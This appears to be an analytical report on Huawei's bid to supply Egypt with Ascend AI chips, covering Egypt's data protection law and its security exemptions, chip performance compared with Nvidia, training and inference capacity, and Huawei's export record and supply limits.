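Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law, Law No. 151, appears at first to restrict a system like this. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi signed it in July 2020. The English text in ACC's *Law No. 151 of 2020 Promulgating the Personal Data Protection Law* classifies biometric data, which would include face templates, as sensitive. Under Article 12, an organisation needs a licence from the Personal Data Protection Center, the regulator the law created, before collecting or processing such data. It also needs the person's explicit written consent, except where the law authorises otherwise. Article 26 provides for separate licences for cameras in public places.

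The executive regulations, the secondary rules needed to put the law into practice, require operators of public cameras to display a visible notice, according to *From Policy to Practice*, a summary by the regional law firm Al Tamimi & Company. They also prohibit facial recognition unless a law explicitly authorises it or the person consents. Tech Hive Advisory's *Review of Egypt's Executive Regulation for the Personal Data Protection Law* puts the licence fee at 1,000 Egyptian pounds, about $20, for three years, and notes that operators may not send footage abroad without a valid reason.

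The law required the communications minister to issue these rules within six months, but the minister took about five years. They are dated 1 November 2025, although the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the public first saw them on 25 December. Organisations had one year from the formal date to comply, so the deadline was 1 November 2026, about two months after Huawei's bid became public.

The regulator had told organisations to expect no leniency after that date if they weren't making a genuine effort, according to Mondaq's *Egypt Personal Data Protection Law*. Officials show some signs of applying the law. In late November the financial regulator ordered companies to amend their insurance documents to comply with it, according to *اشتراط الموافقة المسبقة من العميل* (2026) in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk.

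Licensing is less settled. The law gives the regulator 90 days to decide on a complete application, while the regulations allow 90 *working* days, over a month longer. If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the application counts as rejected. Masaar, an Egyptian digital-rights group, pointed out the mismatch in *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), a week before the deadline, and warned that a company could lose its legal status simply because officials were slow. theCUBE Research wrote in September that the regulator was not yet operational, but that was at least partly out of date by late October, when the regulator had published application guidelines.

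However, very little of this would apply to a police or military system. Article 3 of the provisions that brought the law into force excludes "personal data which is held by the national security authorities". The law defines those authorities as the presidency, the defence ministry, the interior ministry, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency. The interior ministry runs both the police and the civil registry, so the exemption probably covers the population database as well as the people searching it.

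The same article also excludes any other data the security authorities choose "for other considerations", a phrase it does not define. It excludes data processed to carry out a legal provision and data connected with investigations and court cases. A police search for a suspect could fall under several of these exclusions at once.

The security authorities can also require the regulator to order a company or ministry to handle the personal data it holds in a particular way by a set date. The English translations disagree on what such an order can require. In ACC's version, the regulator can order the organisation to "make available, or circulate" the data. In Andersen's *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026), it can instead order the organisation to restrict access or suspend circulation. This matters for a shared government data centre because the police could use the provision to obtain a hospital's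 records under ACC's wording, but only to have them hidden or changed under Andersen's. Only the Arabic text has legal force, so neither translation settles the matter.

The regulator is not very independent of the security services. Article 20 gives it an 11-member board chaired by the communications minister. Four seats belong to the defence ministry, the interior ministry, the intelligence service and the Administrative Control Authority. Decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the members present. If all 11 attend, a proposal needs eight votes, so the four security members can block it by voting together.

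Rights groups objected to the exemption early on. Access Now's *Egypt's new data protection law* called the exclusions, especially the one for national security authorities, a "major red flag". Masaar (2021) argued that legislators should have exempted particular types of information instead of everything these bodies hold. A narrower rule could have exempted the files of a current terrorism investigation and still limited how long police may keep records of the movements of people they don't suspect of anything.

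Civilian users of the data centres would have less freedom. The health ministry isn't on the list of security authorities, and medical records are sensitive data, so to process them it would ordinarily need a licence and either consent or another legal basis. If Huawei's engineers in China could view the records while repairing a fault, that could count as a transfer abroad, because the law's definition includes displaying data or making it available outside Egypt. Article 14 allows such transfers only with a licence and only to countries that protect data at least as well as Egypt does.

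It is less certain how the law would treat Huawei or iFlytek as police contractors. The exemption covers data that a security authority "holds". If a company processed that data on its own staff's computers, a court might have to decide who held it. The authorities could avoid the question by using their power to exclude other data from the law.

### American restrictions and civilian uses

An American system would be subject to the same Egyptian law, including the interior ministry's exemption. Face recognition also runs well on Nvidia's accelerators, and database queries work the same way on any maker's servers. theCUBE Research points out that Egypt could close this legal gap without waiting for the United States or China.

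American officials could attach conditions to the export licences that Egypt needs for Nvidia's chips, but Al-Eqtisadiah reports none against surveillance. theCUBE Research says that neither bidder imposes restrictions. That is too strong for the American side, because no American bid was known. No restriction from Huawei has come to light, so the claim may be right about Huawei, but it can't be confirmed without the full proposal.

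The same computing could also do useful, harmless work. In his interview with Alhurra, Azzam listed healthcare, education, agriculture, manufacturing, energy and public utilities, and thought 2,008 chips were a reasonable first step for medium-sized government and business applications. He said universities and start-ups might develop applications for Arab and African markets that have little AI computing if they could use the machines too. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that Huawei has been courting African governments, including Egypt's, over education and healthcare.

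iFlytek's original speciality would fit some of the Egyptian government's existing plans. An Arabic version of its software might take notes in hospitals or schools, much as the courts' existing speech recogniser does for their minutes. None of that requires the population database.

The same inference chips can screen eye scans or read number plates, and an operator can switch between the two by loading a different model, perhaps in a few minutes. Enforcing a promise to use the centres for hospitals would therefore require terms in the contract or the export licence, and an inspector with access to records of what the machines have run. No published account of Huawei's offer mentions such terms or an inspector.

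## How powerful are 2,008 Ascend chips?

On paper, Huawei's 2,008 chips would do about as much training arithmetic as 350 to 390 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. That matches Bloomberg's estimate, reported by Al-Eqtisadiah, that the order would equal a few hundred of the strongest Nvidia chips on sale, assuming 950DT chips and the usual training settings. But the estimate is too low for inference, and the order would equal fewer of the chips Nvidia is now starting to ship.

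### The chips side by side

Engineers state an accelerator's peak speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions (10¹⁵) of arithmetic operations a second. The figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The BF16 format uses 16 bits and FP8 uses eight. A chip usually handles the shorter numbers about twice as fast, so comparing one company's FP8 speed with another's BF16 speed will give a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

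Nvidia also quotes some "sparse" speeds, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip. Most training doesn't work that way, so the table uses "dense" speeds, which for the B300 are half the figures Nvidia advertises. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| Chip | BF16 peak, PFLOPS | FP8 peak, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Power per chip |
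|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 0.32 | no FP8 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.39 TB/s | 400 W (chip alone) |
| Huawei 910C | 0.78 | no FP8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s | – |
| Huawei 950DT | 0.49 | 0.92 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s | about 1,560 W (share of cabinet) |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,400 W (chip alone) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 2,500 W (share of whole site) |

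The 950DT figures are Huawei's published figures for a 64-chip cabinet, divided by 64. The B300 figures come from Nvidia's page for its 72-chip GB300 rack, except the power draw, which is from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Nvidia lists the Rubin chip separately. The memory and link speeds for the 910C come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

The 910B row is the least certain. It relies on EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an entry in an online chip database that repeats Huawei's claims. The listed speed of 0.32 PFLOPS may be a little low, because CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the same figure for the best version of the chip's predecessor and describes the 910B as faster.

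The 950DT is slower than the older 910C in BF16. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explains that Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, probably because its Chinese manufacturer gets fewer faulty chips that way. The 950DT makes up for this by supporting FP8, which the 910C doesn't, and by reading its memory faster. Its FP8 speed is still only about half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

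The 950DT Huawei now lists is also weaker than the one it announced. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 144 GB of memory in his keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The cabinet delivers 0.92 PFLOPS and 96 GB per chip, and Huawei's eight-chip air-cooled server delivers only 0.80 PFLOPS per chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei also lists a 144 GB version, but the chips shipping in 2026 will probably have 96 GB.

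The series also includes the 950PR, which does arithmetic as fast as the 950DT but has cheaper and much slower memory. Huawei designed it for processing a user's question rather than generating the answer. The Next Web identifies the chip in the Egyptian offer as the 950DT, which Huawei also intends for training, and the calculations below assume that chip.

### Testing "a few hundred"

If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, their combined BF16 speed would be 2,008 × 0.486, or 976 PFLOPS. One B300 runs at 2.5 PFLOPS, so the order would equal about 390 B300s. The same calculation in FP8 gives 369.

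If the 600 inference chips are the older 910B, the total does not change much. It becomes (1,408 × 0.486) + (600 × 0.32), or 876 PFLOPS, which equals 350 B300s.

The order would equal fewer of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which succeed the B300 and which Nvidia describes as ramping into full production. In BF16, it would equal 244 Rubin chips if all the chips were 950DTs, or 219 if it included the 910Bs. In FP8, the all-950DT order would equal 105, because Nvidia designed Rubin to be especially fast with short numbers. "A few hundred" was a fair description in August 2026, but it is starting to overstate the order's power relative to Nvidia's newest chips.

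Peak speed does not account for the time chips spend waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. The public evidence discussed below suggests that Huawei's Ascend chips have lower utilisation than Nvidia's chips.

The Ascend chips compare better with B300s on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its memory, than on arithmetic. Bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic does, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips have to read the model's numbers from memory again for each token, although one read can serve many users. The 2,008 950DTs would have a combined bandwidth of 8,032 TB/s, as much as about 1,000 B300s. If the inference clusters used 910Bs instead, the total would match about 820 B300s.

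Mohamed Azzam, a technology-management specialist, told Alhurra that Huawei's processors were a less expensive alternative to Nvidia's. Whether he is right depends on whether the chips are used to train models or to run them. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no authoritative price, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the 2,008 Huawei chips would cost $40 million. Matching their arithmetic speed would take 390 B300s, costing about $16 million, while matching their memory bandwidth would take about 1,000, costing $40 million. Huawei's offer could therefore be competitive for running models, but it would be an expensive way to train them unless Huawei or the Chinese government discounted the chips heavily.

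### What the training cloud could train

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's internal numbers. Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it.

The 1,408 training chips have a BF16 peak of 684 PFLOPS. If they achieved 30% of that, an assumed rate, they would perform 5.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days:

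684 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.3 × 10²³

Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of computing often train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, the cluster could train a model of about 67 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens in a month. Training in FP8 at the same utilisation would raise this to about 92 billion parameters. If utilisation fell to 15% in BF16, the limit would be 47 billion. A government that expected heavy use might prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and the cluster could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens in the same month.

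These sizes are for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the cluster could train one with more parameters in total.

The cluster could train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on a further 10 billion tokens of Egyptian documents in about six hours. The training cloud seems to have ample capacity for this kind of adaptation, and enough to build a respectable national model from scratch.

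Egypt's training cloud is far too small to compete with the leading AI companies. Epoch AI writes that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia's standard design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined BF16 peak of 160,000 PFLOPS, about 234 times that of Egypt's training cloud. At equal utilisation, such a site would do a month of the training cloud's work in about three hours. Nvidia projects the chips needed for a large training run using the example of a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month.

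Other governments are also buying on a much larger scale. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a Japanese national project whose 27,500 Rubin chips would together have over 100 times the peak speed of Egypt's order.

### How many people the inference clusters could serve

Estimates of inference capacity are rougher, because the speed depends on the model, the software and how long users will wait. Xu claimed that a system of 8,192 950DTs would generate 19.6 million tokens a second, or about 2,400 per chip. That was a projection for a chip due more than a year later, and Xu didn't name the model in the speech.

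Measurements on Nvidia's hardware suggest a more cautious estimate. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which each chip in a GB300 rack produced between 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second, depending on the software, while each user received about 35 a second. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth, so it is reasonable to assume that each chip in a well-run Ascend system would produce about half the lower result, or 1,000 tokens a second.

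At that rate, 600 of the 950DT chips would produce 600,000 tokens a second and could write about 17,000 answers at once. If each user asks ten questions a day and receives 500 tokens in reply to each, and peak demand is three times the average, the clusters could serve about 3.5 million people. With 910Bs, which have 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, they could serve about 1.4 million.

Either would probably be enough for an assistant used by civil servants, but not for one that most Egyptians used daily. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, would use up the capacity sooner. Nvidia says they consume up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. If every user consumed 15 times as many tokens, the capacity would fall from 3.5 million users to about 230,000. Surveillance video would also use some of the capacity.

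### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In his 2025 speech, Xu said that chip manufacturing in mainland China would lag for a relatively long time, so Huawei would build large linked systems, which it calls SuperPoDs, from the chips it could get. The first SuperPoD to sell widely linked 384 910C chips and had a peak speed of 300 PFLOPS. That was almost double the speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Each Ascend chip had a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei's system was faster overall because it used five times as many.

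The hard part is connecting the chips. Nvidia's fastest network links at most 72 chips, all in one rack, and lets each send data to any other at full speed. Huawei has done this with 384 chips. It can't do so with thousands, according to Epoch AI, so its largest design links 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a group, and then eight groups. The 950DT's link speed in the table is how fast a chip can send data into this network. Data may reach a distant chip more slowly, because it crosses shared connections that may be congested.

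Egypt's order would raise this problem in a mild form. The 1,408 training chips would fill exactly 22 of Huawei's 64-chip cabinets, so Huawei probably planned to use them. Its product page lists groups of 64 or 1,024 chips. A job that used the whole training cloud would therefore run across more than one group, and communication between groups is likely to be slower. Ministries adapting existing models would rarely notice the slowdown, because one cabinet has about 6 terabytes of memory, several times what a 70-billion-parameter model needs during training.

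Using more chips also takes more electricity. Huawei lists a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts for its eight-chip server, and Nvidia lists the same for its eight-chip DGX B300. Huawei's server has a BF16 peak of 3.4 PFLOPS, while Nvidia's has about 18, based on the dense speeds that the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists for the B300. Huawei's server therefore uses about five times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. With Huawei's liquid-cooled cabinets, the ratio is closer to four.

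The 22 cabinets would draw about 2.2 megawatts, and the 75 eight-chip servers holding the 600 inference chips would draw another 1.1 megawatts. Nvidia servers with the same BF16 peak would need about 0.8 megawatts. At an assumed electricity price of 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 2.5 megawatts would cost about $1.1 million a year. Egypt could afford that, and it is small next to the price of the chips. But needing about four times as much power would be a serious handicap in the "mega" data centres that Egypt's ministers hope to attract.

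### CANN and CUDA

A developer usually writes a model in a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each step, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, to a small program called a kernel, written for that type of chip. Other software divides the model among many chips and schedules the exchange of results between them, ideally while they are doing other calculations. CUDA and its libraries do this for Nvidia's chips, and CANN does it for Ascend.

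A missing or slow kernel delays the model, and writing a better one takes skill and knowledge of the chip. Nvidia has had years of help with this from leading AI companies, whose engineers push its chips to their limits and report problems. Huawei released CANN in 2018, but Epoch AI judges it to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

Changing the software can affect speed more than changing from one generation of chips to another. In the GB300 tests, identical hardware produced either 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second, depending on which program managed the inference.

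Huawei is trying to catch up. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei has since released many of CANN's components. Outside engineers can use the published code to find and fix faults without waiting for Huawei. Epoch AI also reports that the company is making Ascend work with PyTorch and other popular tools. The 950 series supports CUDA's style of programming, in which thousands of small threads apply the same instruction to different pieces of data. Earlier Ascend chips couldn't run code written that way, so programmers had to restructure it.

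The choice of inference chip changes the total computing power only slightly, but it matters more to Egypt's engineers. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950 series uses an entirely new instruction set. If Huawei supplied 910Bs for inference, the engineers would have to train models on one design and run them on another. They would also have to convert any model stored in FP8, because the 910B doesn't support that format.

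### Ascend in practice

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that DeepSeek and another leading Chinese developer, Moonshot, were still using Nvidia hardware.

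DeepSeek's experience is fairly strong evidence that training on Ascend was difficult in 2025, because its engineers are unusually good at getting the most out of hardware and had the manufacturer's help. It is weaker evidence about Egypt's prospects, because DeepSeek was attempting a frontier model and the 950DT did not yet exist. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend, which shows a full training run is possible, at least for engineers who work alongside the chip's designers.

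Ascend has a better record in inference. According to Xu, Huawei's cloud business served DeepSeek's models to a fast-growing number of users in early 2025, and its engineers worked until the end of April so the 910B and 910C could keep up with demand. By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems for over 20 customers, in industries including telecoms and manufacturing. These are Huawei's own claims, but customers who bought at that scale presumably found some use for the systems.

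DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. On paper, the 910C's peak BF16 performance is 79% of the H100's (0.78 versus 0.99 PFLOPS). If the two figures are comparable, the 910C lost about a quarter of its expected performance relative to the H100. Applying this rough estimate to the Egyptian order would reduce its equivalent from 390 B300s to about 300.

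That discount may not apply to the 950DT, which has a different design and less mature software. Huawei didn't plan to release the chip until the last quarter of 2026, and its published speeds are still specifications rather than results from customers' work. Egypt could learn more before signing a contract by asking Huawei to run Karnak, the national Arabic model, on one 64-chip cabinet and measuring the speed.

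## Has Huawei sold Ascend chips abroad before, and can it supply them?

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a delivery of Ascend chips to a foreign buyer, so Egyptian officials had no confirmed foreign customer to ask about the hardware. Huawei can almost certainly make 2,008 chips, but Chinese companies already want more than it can produce, so sending chips to Egypt would leave fewer to sell at home.

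### Offers that led to no known sale

In mid-2025, Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Thailand its older 910B chips, in quantities in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It also offered remote use of a system in China built from the better 910C. Huawei wasn't prepared to export the 910C because it had too few, and it preferred to sell those to Chinese firms that couldn't buy the best American chips.

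Organisations in the Emirates showed no interest, and the state of talks in Thailand was unclear. One person described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government agency, as advanced, but no purchase has become public. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had both recently agreed to buy American chips in far larger numbers.

Huawei's plans for South Korea are more concrete. Balian Wang, the head of Huawei Korea, said in December 2025 that the company would start selling AI hardware there in 2026, in whole clusters rather than single chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year*. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* reports that Huawei later signed up two local distributors and scheduled the launch of the 950 series for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei says its 950PR costs about a quarter as much as the H20,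 a chip Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules for China. Korean industry observers expected resistance because of security worries, high power use and the difficulty of switching away from Huawei's software later. No Korean customer is publicly known.

Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to put its newest Ascend chips in its own data centres there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Customers would rent time on the chips instead of buying them. Chen gave no timetable and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of use in China. Huawei could in principle do the same in Egypt, where it already has a cloud region, but the Egyptian government's tender is for government-owned data centres.

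### Malaysia's announcement and retreat

Malaysia's plan for a national AI system on Huawei chips lasted about a day. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said Malaysia would be the first country to switch on Ascend servers "at national scale". In her prepared speech, she promised 3,000 units by 2026 and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2025).

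The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning that Chinese companies were now exporting chips and models together. The same day, Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei, but gave no reason.

On 21 May the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) went further, describing the system in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) as a private venture between Huawei and a Malaysian company, Skyvast. MITI said the government had not "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" it. The ministry promised full compliance with applicable export control laws, but also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests".

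The ministry was right that this was not a government purchase, but the government had more to do with the project than the ministry's statement suggests. A month earlier, Malaysia's digital ministry had announced an agreement between Huawei and Skyvast that named Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. Skyvast also planned to reserve half the computing capacity for the public sector, with the Prime Minister's Office among the first users, CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports. Skyvast had allocated $60 million for the 3,000 processors, or $20,000 each.

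The speech implied that much more existed than actually did. Developing Telecoms reports that the first cloud ran on eight Ascend chips, the number in one Skyvast server. Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Both could be true if Skyvast had borrowed the server or a partner had bought it in China. In that case, a few Ascend chips had already left China by May 2025, but nobody has confirmed this.

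American pressure is the most likely reason for the retreat. The US Commerce Department had warned companies against using Ascend chips the week before, and Malaysia was negotiating over a 24% American tariff that Trump had temporarily cut to 10%. Malaysia exported $16.2 billion of chips to the United States in 2024, almost a fifth of American semiconductor imports. The public record doesn't show what American officials privately told the Malaysian government. On the day of MITI's statement, China's commerce ministry applied its own pressure by threatening legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the US measures, according to Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*.

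Malaysia remained interested after the retreat. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a separate 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under domestic control. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked phone company, manages the project, according to Telecompaper. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that nothing had been signed at the time. A Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg report, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the government saw the choice as purely commercial, according to one person familiar with its discussions.

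By November the Malaysian government was publicly taking care not to offend the United States. It told data centres to follow American chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A few days later it urged them to cut ties with seven firms that the US government had just added to the Entity List (Goh, *US AI chip blacklist*, 2026). Neither step rules out buying from Huawei, but both suggest that Malaysia still highly values access to American chips.

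The Malaysian case is a reason to wait for a signed contract and a delivery before treating an Egyptian announcement as a sale, but it is a poor guide to whether Egypt would give way to American pressure. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA, and losing access to American chips would put much of that at risk. Egypt has less to lose because its data-centre industry is small, though ministers want American cloud companies to help expand it. Malaysia could also disown a private company's project without losing much, whereas the Egyptian government wants these data centres for its own use and would have to find another supplier.

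### Brazil buys from both

Brazil has tried to avoid choosing between Chinese and American technology. On 20 August 2026, six days before the Egyptian bid became public, its government announced about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) of AI investment, divided between the two. Marcela Ayres of Reuters reported that 1.3 billion reais would go to a project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek, the same partners that bid in Egypt. Brazil's national research network will run the project and use it to develop Portuguese-language models, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026).

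The other billion is for a supercomputer that the government will buy through a tender. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reports that it should reach 7,200 petaflops and start operating in late 2027 at a technology park in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte. If the petaflops figure is for the BF16 format, the machine would be over seven times as fast as Egypt's whole order. Nvidia is expected to supply the chips, according to The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026), but the government has not yet chosen a winning bid.

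Luciana Santos, Brazil's science and technology minister, said the government had originally planned to buy one supercomputer but rewrote its AI plan to buy one from each country, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. The government's stated aim was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country".

Buying from both means that engineers have to maintain programs for two kinds of chip, and neither machine can easily take over the other's work. Brazil can spread the extra cost over a large budget. Egypt's order is much smaller, but it splits naturally into a training cloud and inference clusters, which different suppliers could build. The Egyptian government already plans to negotiate with two or more manufacturers, so it might consider this. Brazil can't yet show that the approach works, because its American machine won't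 run until late 2027 at the earliest.

### Why Huawei can't simply make more

To make an accelerator, a factory prints circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies. Another factory then mounts one or more dies beside memory in a single package. The 910C and the 950 chips each contain two main dies. Huawei has had trouble with both the dies and the memory.

Huawei's trouble with dies begins with US export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print the circuits. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's dies, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and gives more chances for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made replacements for the restricted machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors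 into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

Many of the dies SMIC makes don't work. The share that does is called the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC's defect rate isn't public. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimetres, would be perfect. For the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies, the share would be 45%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce about 79 good ones instead of 28, ignoring waste at the edges. Manufacturers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so real yields are probably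 higher. The calculation still shows why Huawei would accept a smaller, slower die.

The tightest limit on Ascend supply in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Export controls prevent the leading suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, from selling their latest products to Chinese chipmakers. China's largest memory company, CXMT, had only begun to increase its HBM production in 2026.

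CXMT can already make the 950PR's slower memory in quantity, but the 950DT needs HBM. Huawei designs its HBM itself but has disclosed little about how it is made, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the memory dies come from abroad, while Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories supply most of them and smugglers supply the rest. If Tom's Hardware is right, the supply of 950DTs is more vulnerable to tighter enforcement.

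Until now Huawei has made up much of the shortfall from stockpiled parts. It obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to Advisor Perspectives, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. It also stockpiled Samsung memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up both stocks by the end of 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend mainly on how fast SMIC and the Chinese memory makers can expand.

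### Production and demand in 2026

Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. Its median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million. A 2025 Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans, summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, gave a maximum of 1.6 million dies, including those for about 600,000 910Cs. That would make fewer chips, between 800,000 and 1 million, depending on how many of the others had one die rather than two.

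Estimates for 2025 vary even more. A senior US official put that year's output at 200,000 chips, and the online journal Just Security cited public reports suggesting 400,000.

| Estimate | Year | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| US official, in Advisor Perspectives | 2025 | 200,000 |
| Just Security | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 2026 | up to 0.8–1 million |
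| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The US official left out the TSMC stockpile, and Just Security's figure covers chips made by SMIC, whereas Epoch AI included chips built from foreign parts. Some reports also count dies while others count finished chips, which can change the total by a factor of two.

Even the lowest figure for 2026 is about 400 times Egypt's order of 2,008 chips. On Epoch AI's estimates, the order would be 0.13% of Huawei's output for the year. If all the chips were 950DTs, they would be 0.6% of that model's supply, or a little over a day's production at an even rate through the second half of the year.

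Chinese customers could easily absorb those chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and 80 times the Egyptian order. Chinese firms are also seeking large numbers of American chips. The US government approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, about twice as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt, though not all the approved chips will necessarily be delivered.

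By September 2026 Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. If Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 was right before the increase, the chip would now cost $32,000, and Egypt's 2,008 chips would cost about $64 million instead of $40 million. Huawei might charge Egypt less to win the contract, but Chinese customers would have bought those chips at full price.

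### Why offer the 950DT?

The Next Web sees the Egyptian bid as a chance for Huawei to show that it can now supply foreign customers. Huawei withheld its best chip from them in 2025 but offered Egypt the 950DT. An obvious explanation is that Huawei has more good chips to spare.

The production figures only modestly support this. Bloomberg's 2025 report implies that Huawei made about 300,000 910Cs that year, so an order of 2,008 would have taken 0.7% of them, or 2% on Just Security's lower figure of 100,000. The same order would take 0.6% of the 950DTs expected in 2026. Huawei could have supplied a couple of thousand 910Cs in 2025 if it had made a foreign customer enough of a priority, so its priorities may have changed more than its supply.

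Huawei has good commercial reasons for such a change. It showed its 950 cluster to foreign buyers at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, and a government using the newest model would be a better advertisement than one using old stock. The Straits Times also describes Huawei as leading a state-backed campaign to export Chinese technology.

Huawei may also be counting on chips it hasn't made yet. It submitted the bid before the 950DT's planned release, and the 12-month schedule would let it deliver many of the chips in 2027. By then CXMT should be making more memory, while the foreign parts for the 910C may have run out. According to Stan, the 950 line was still in limited production in September. That could explain why Huawei left open using 910Bs for Egypt's 600 inference chips.

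Malaysia's interest in the 910C may be better evidence that supply has eased. Huawei refused to export that chip in 2025, and Malaysia would be unlikely to consider it for a national project if Huawei still refused. But Chinese customers may instead now prefer the 950 series, leaving Huawei with older chips to sell abroad.

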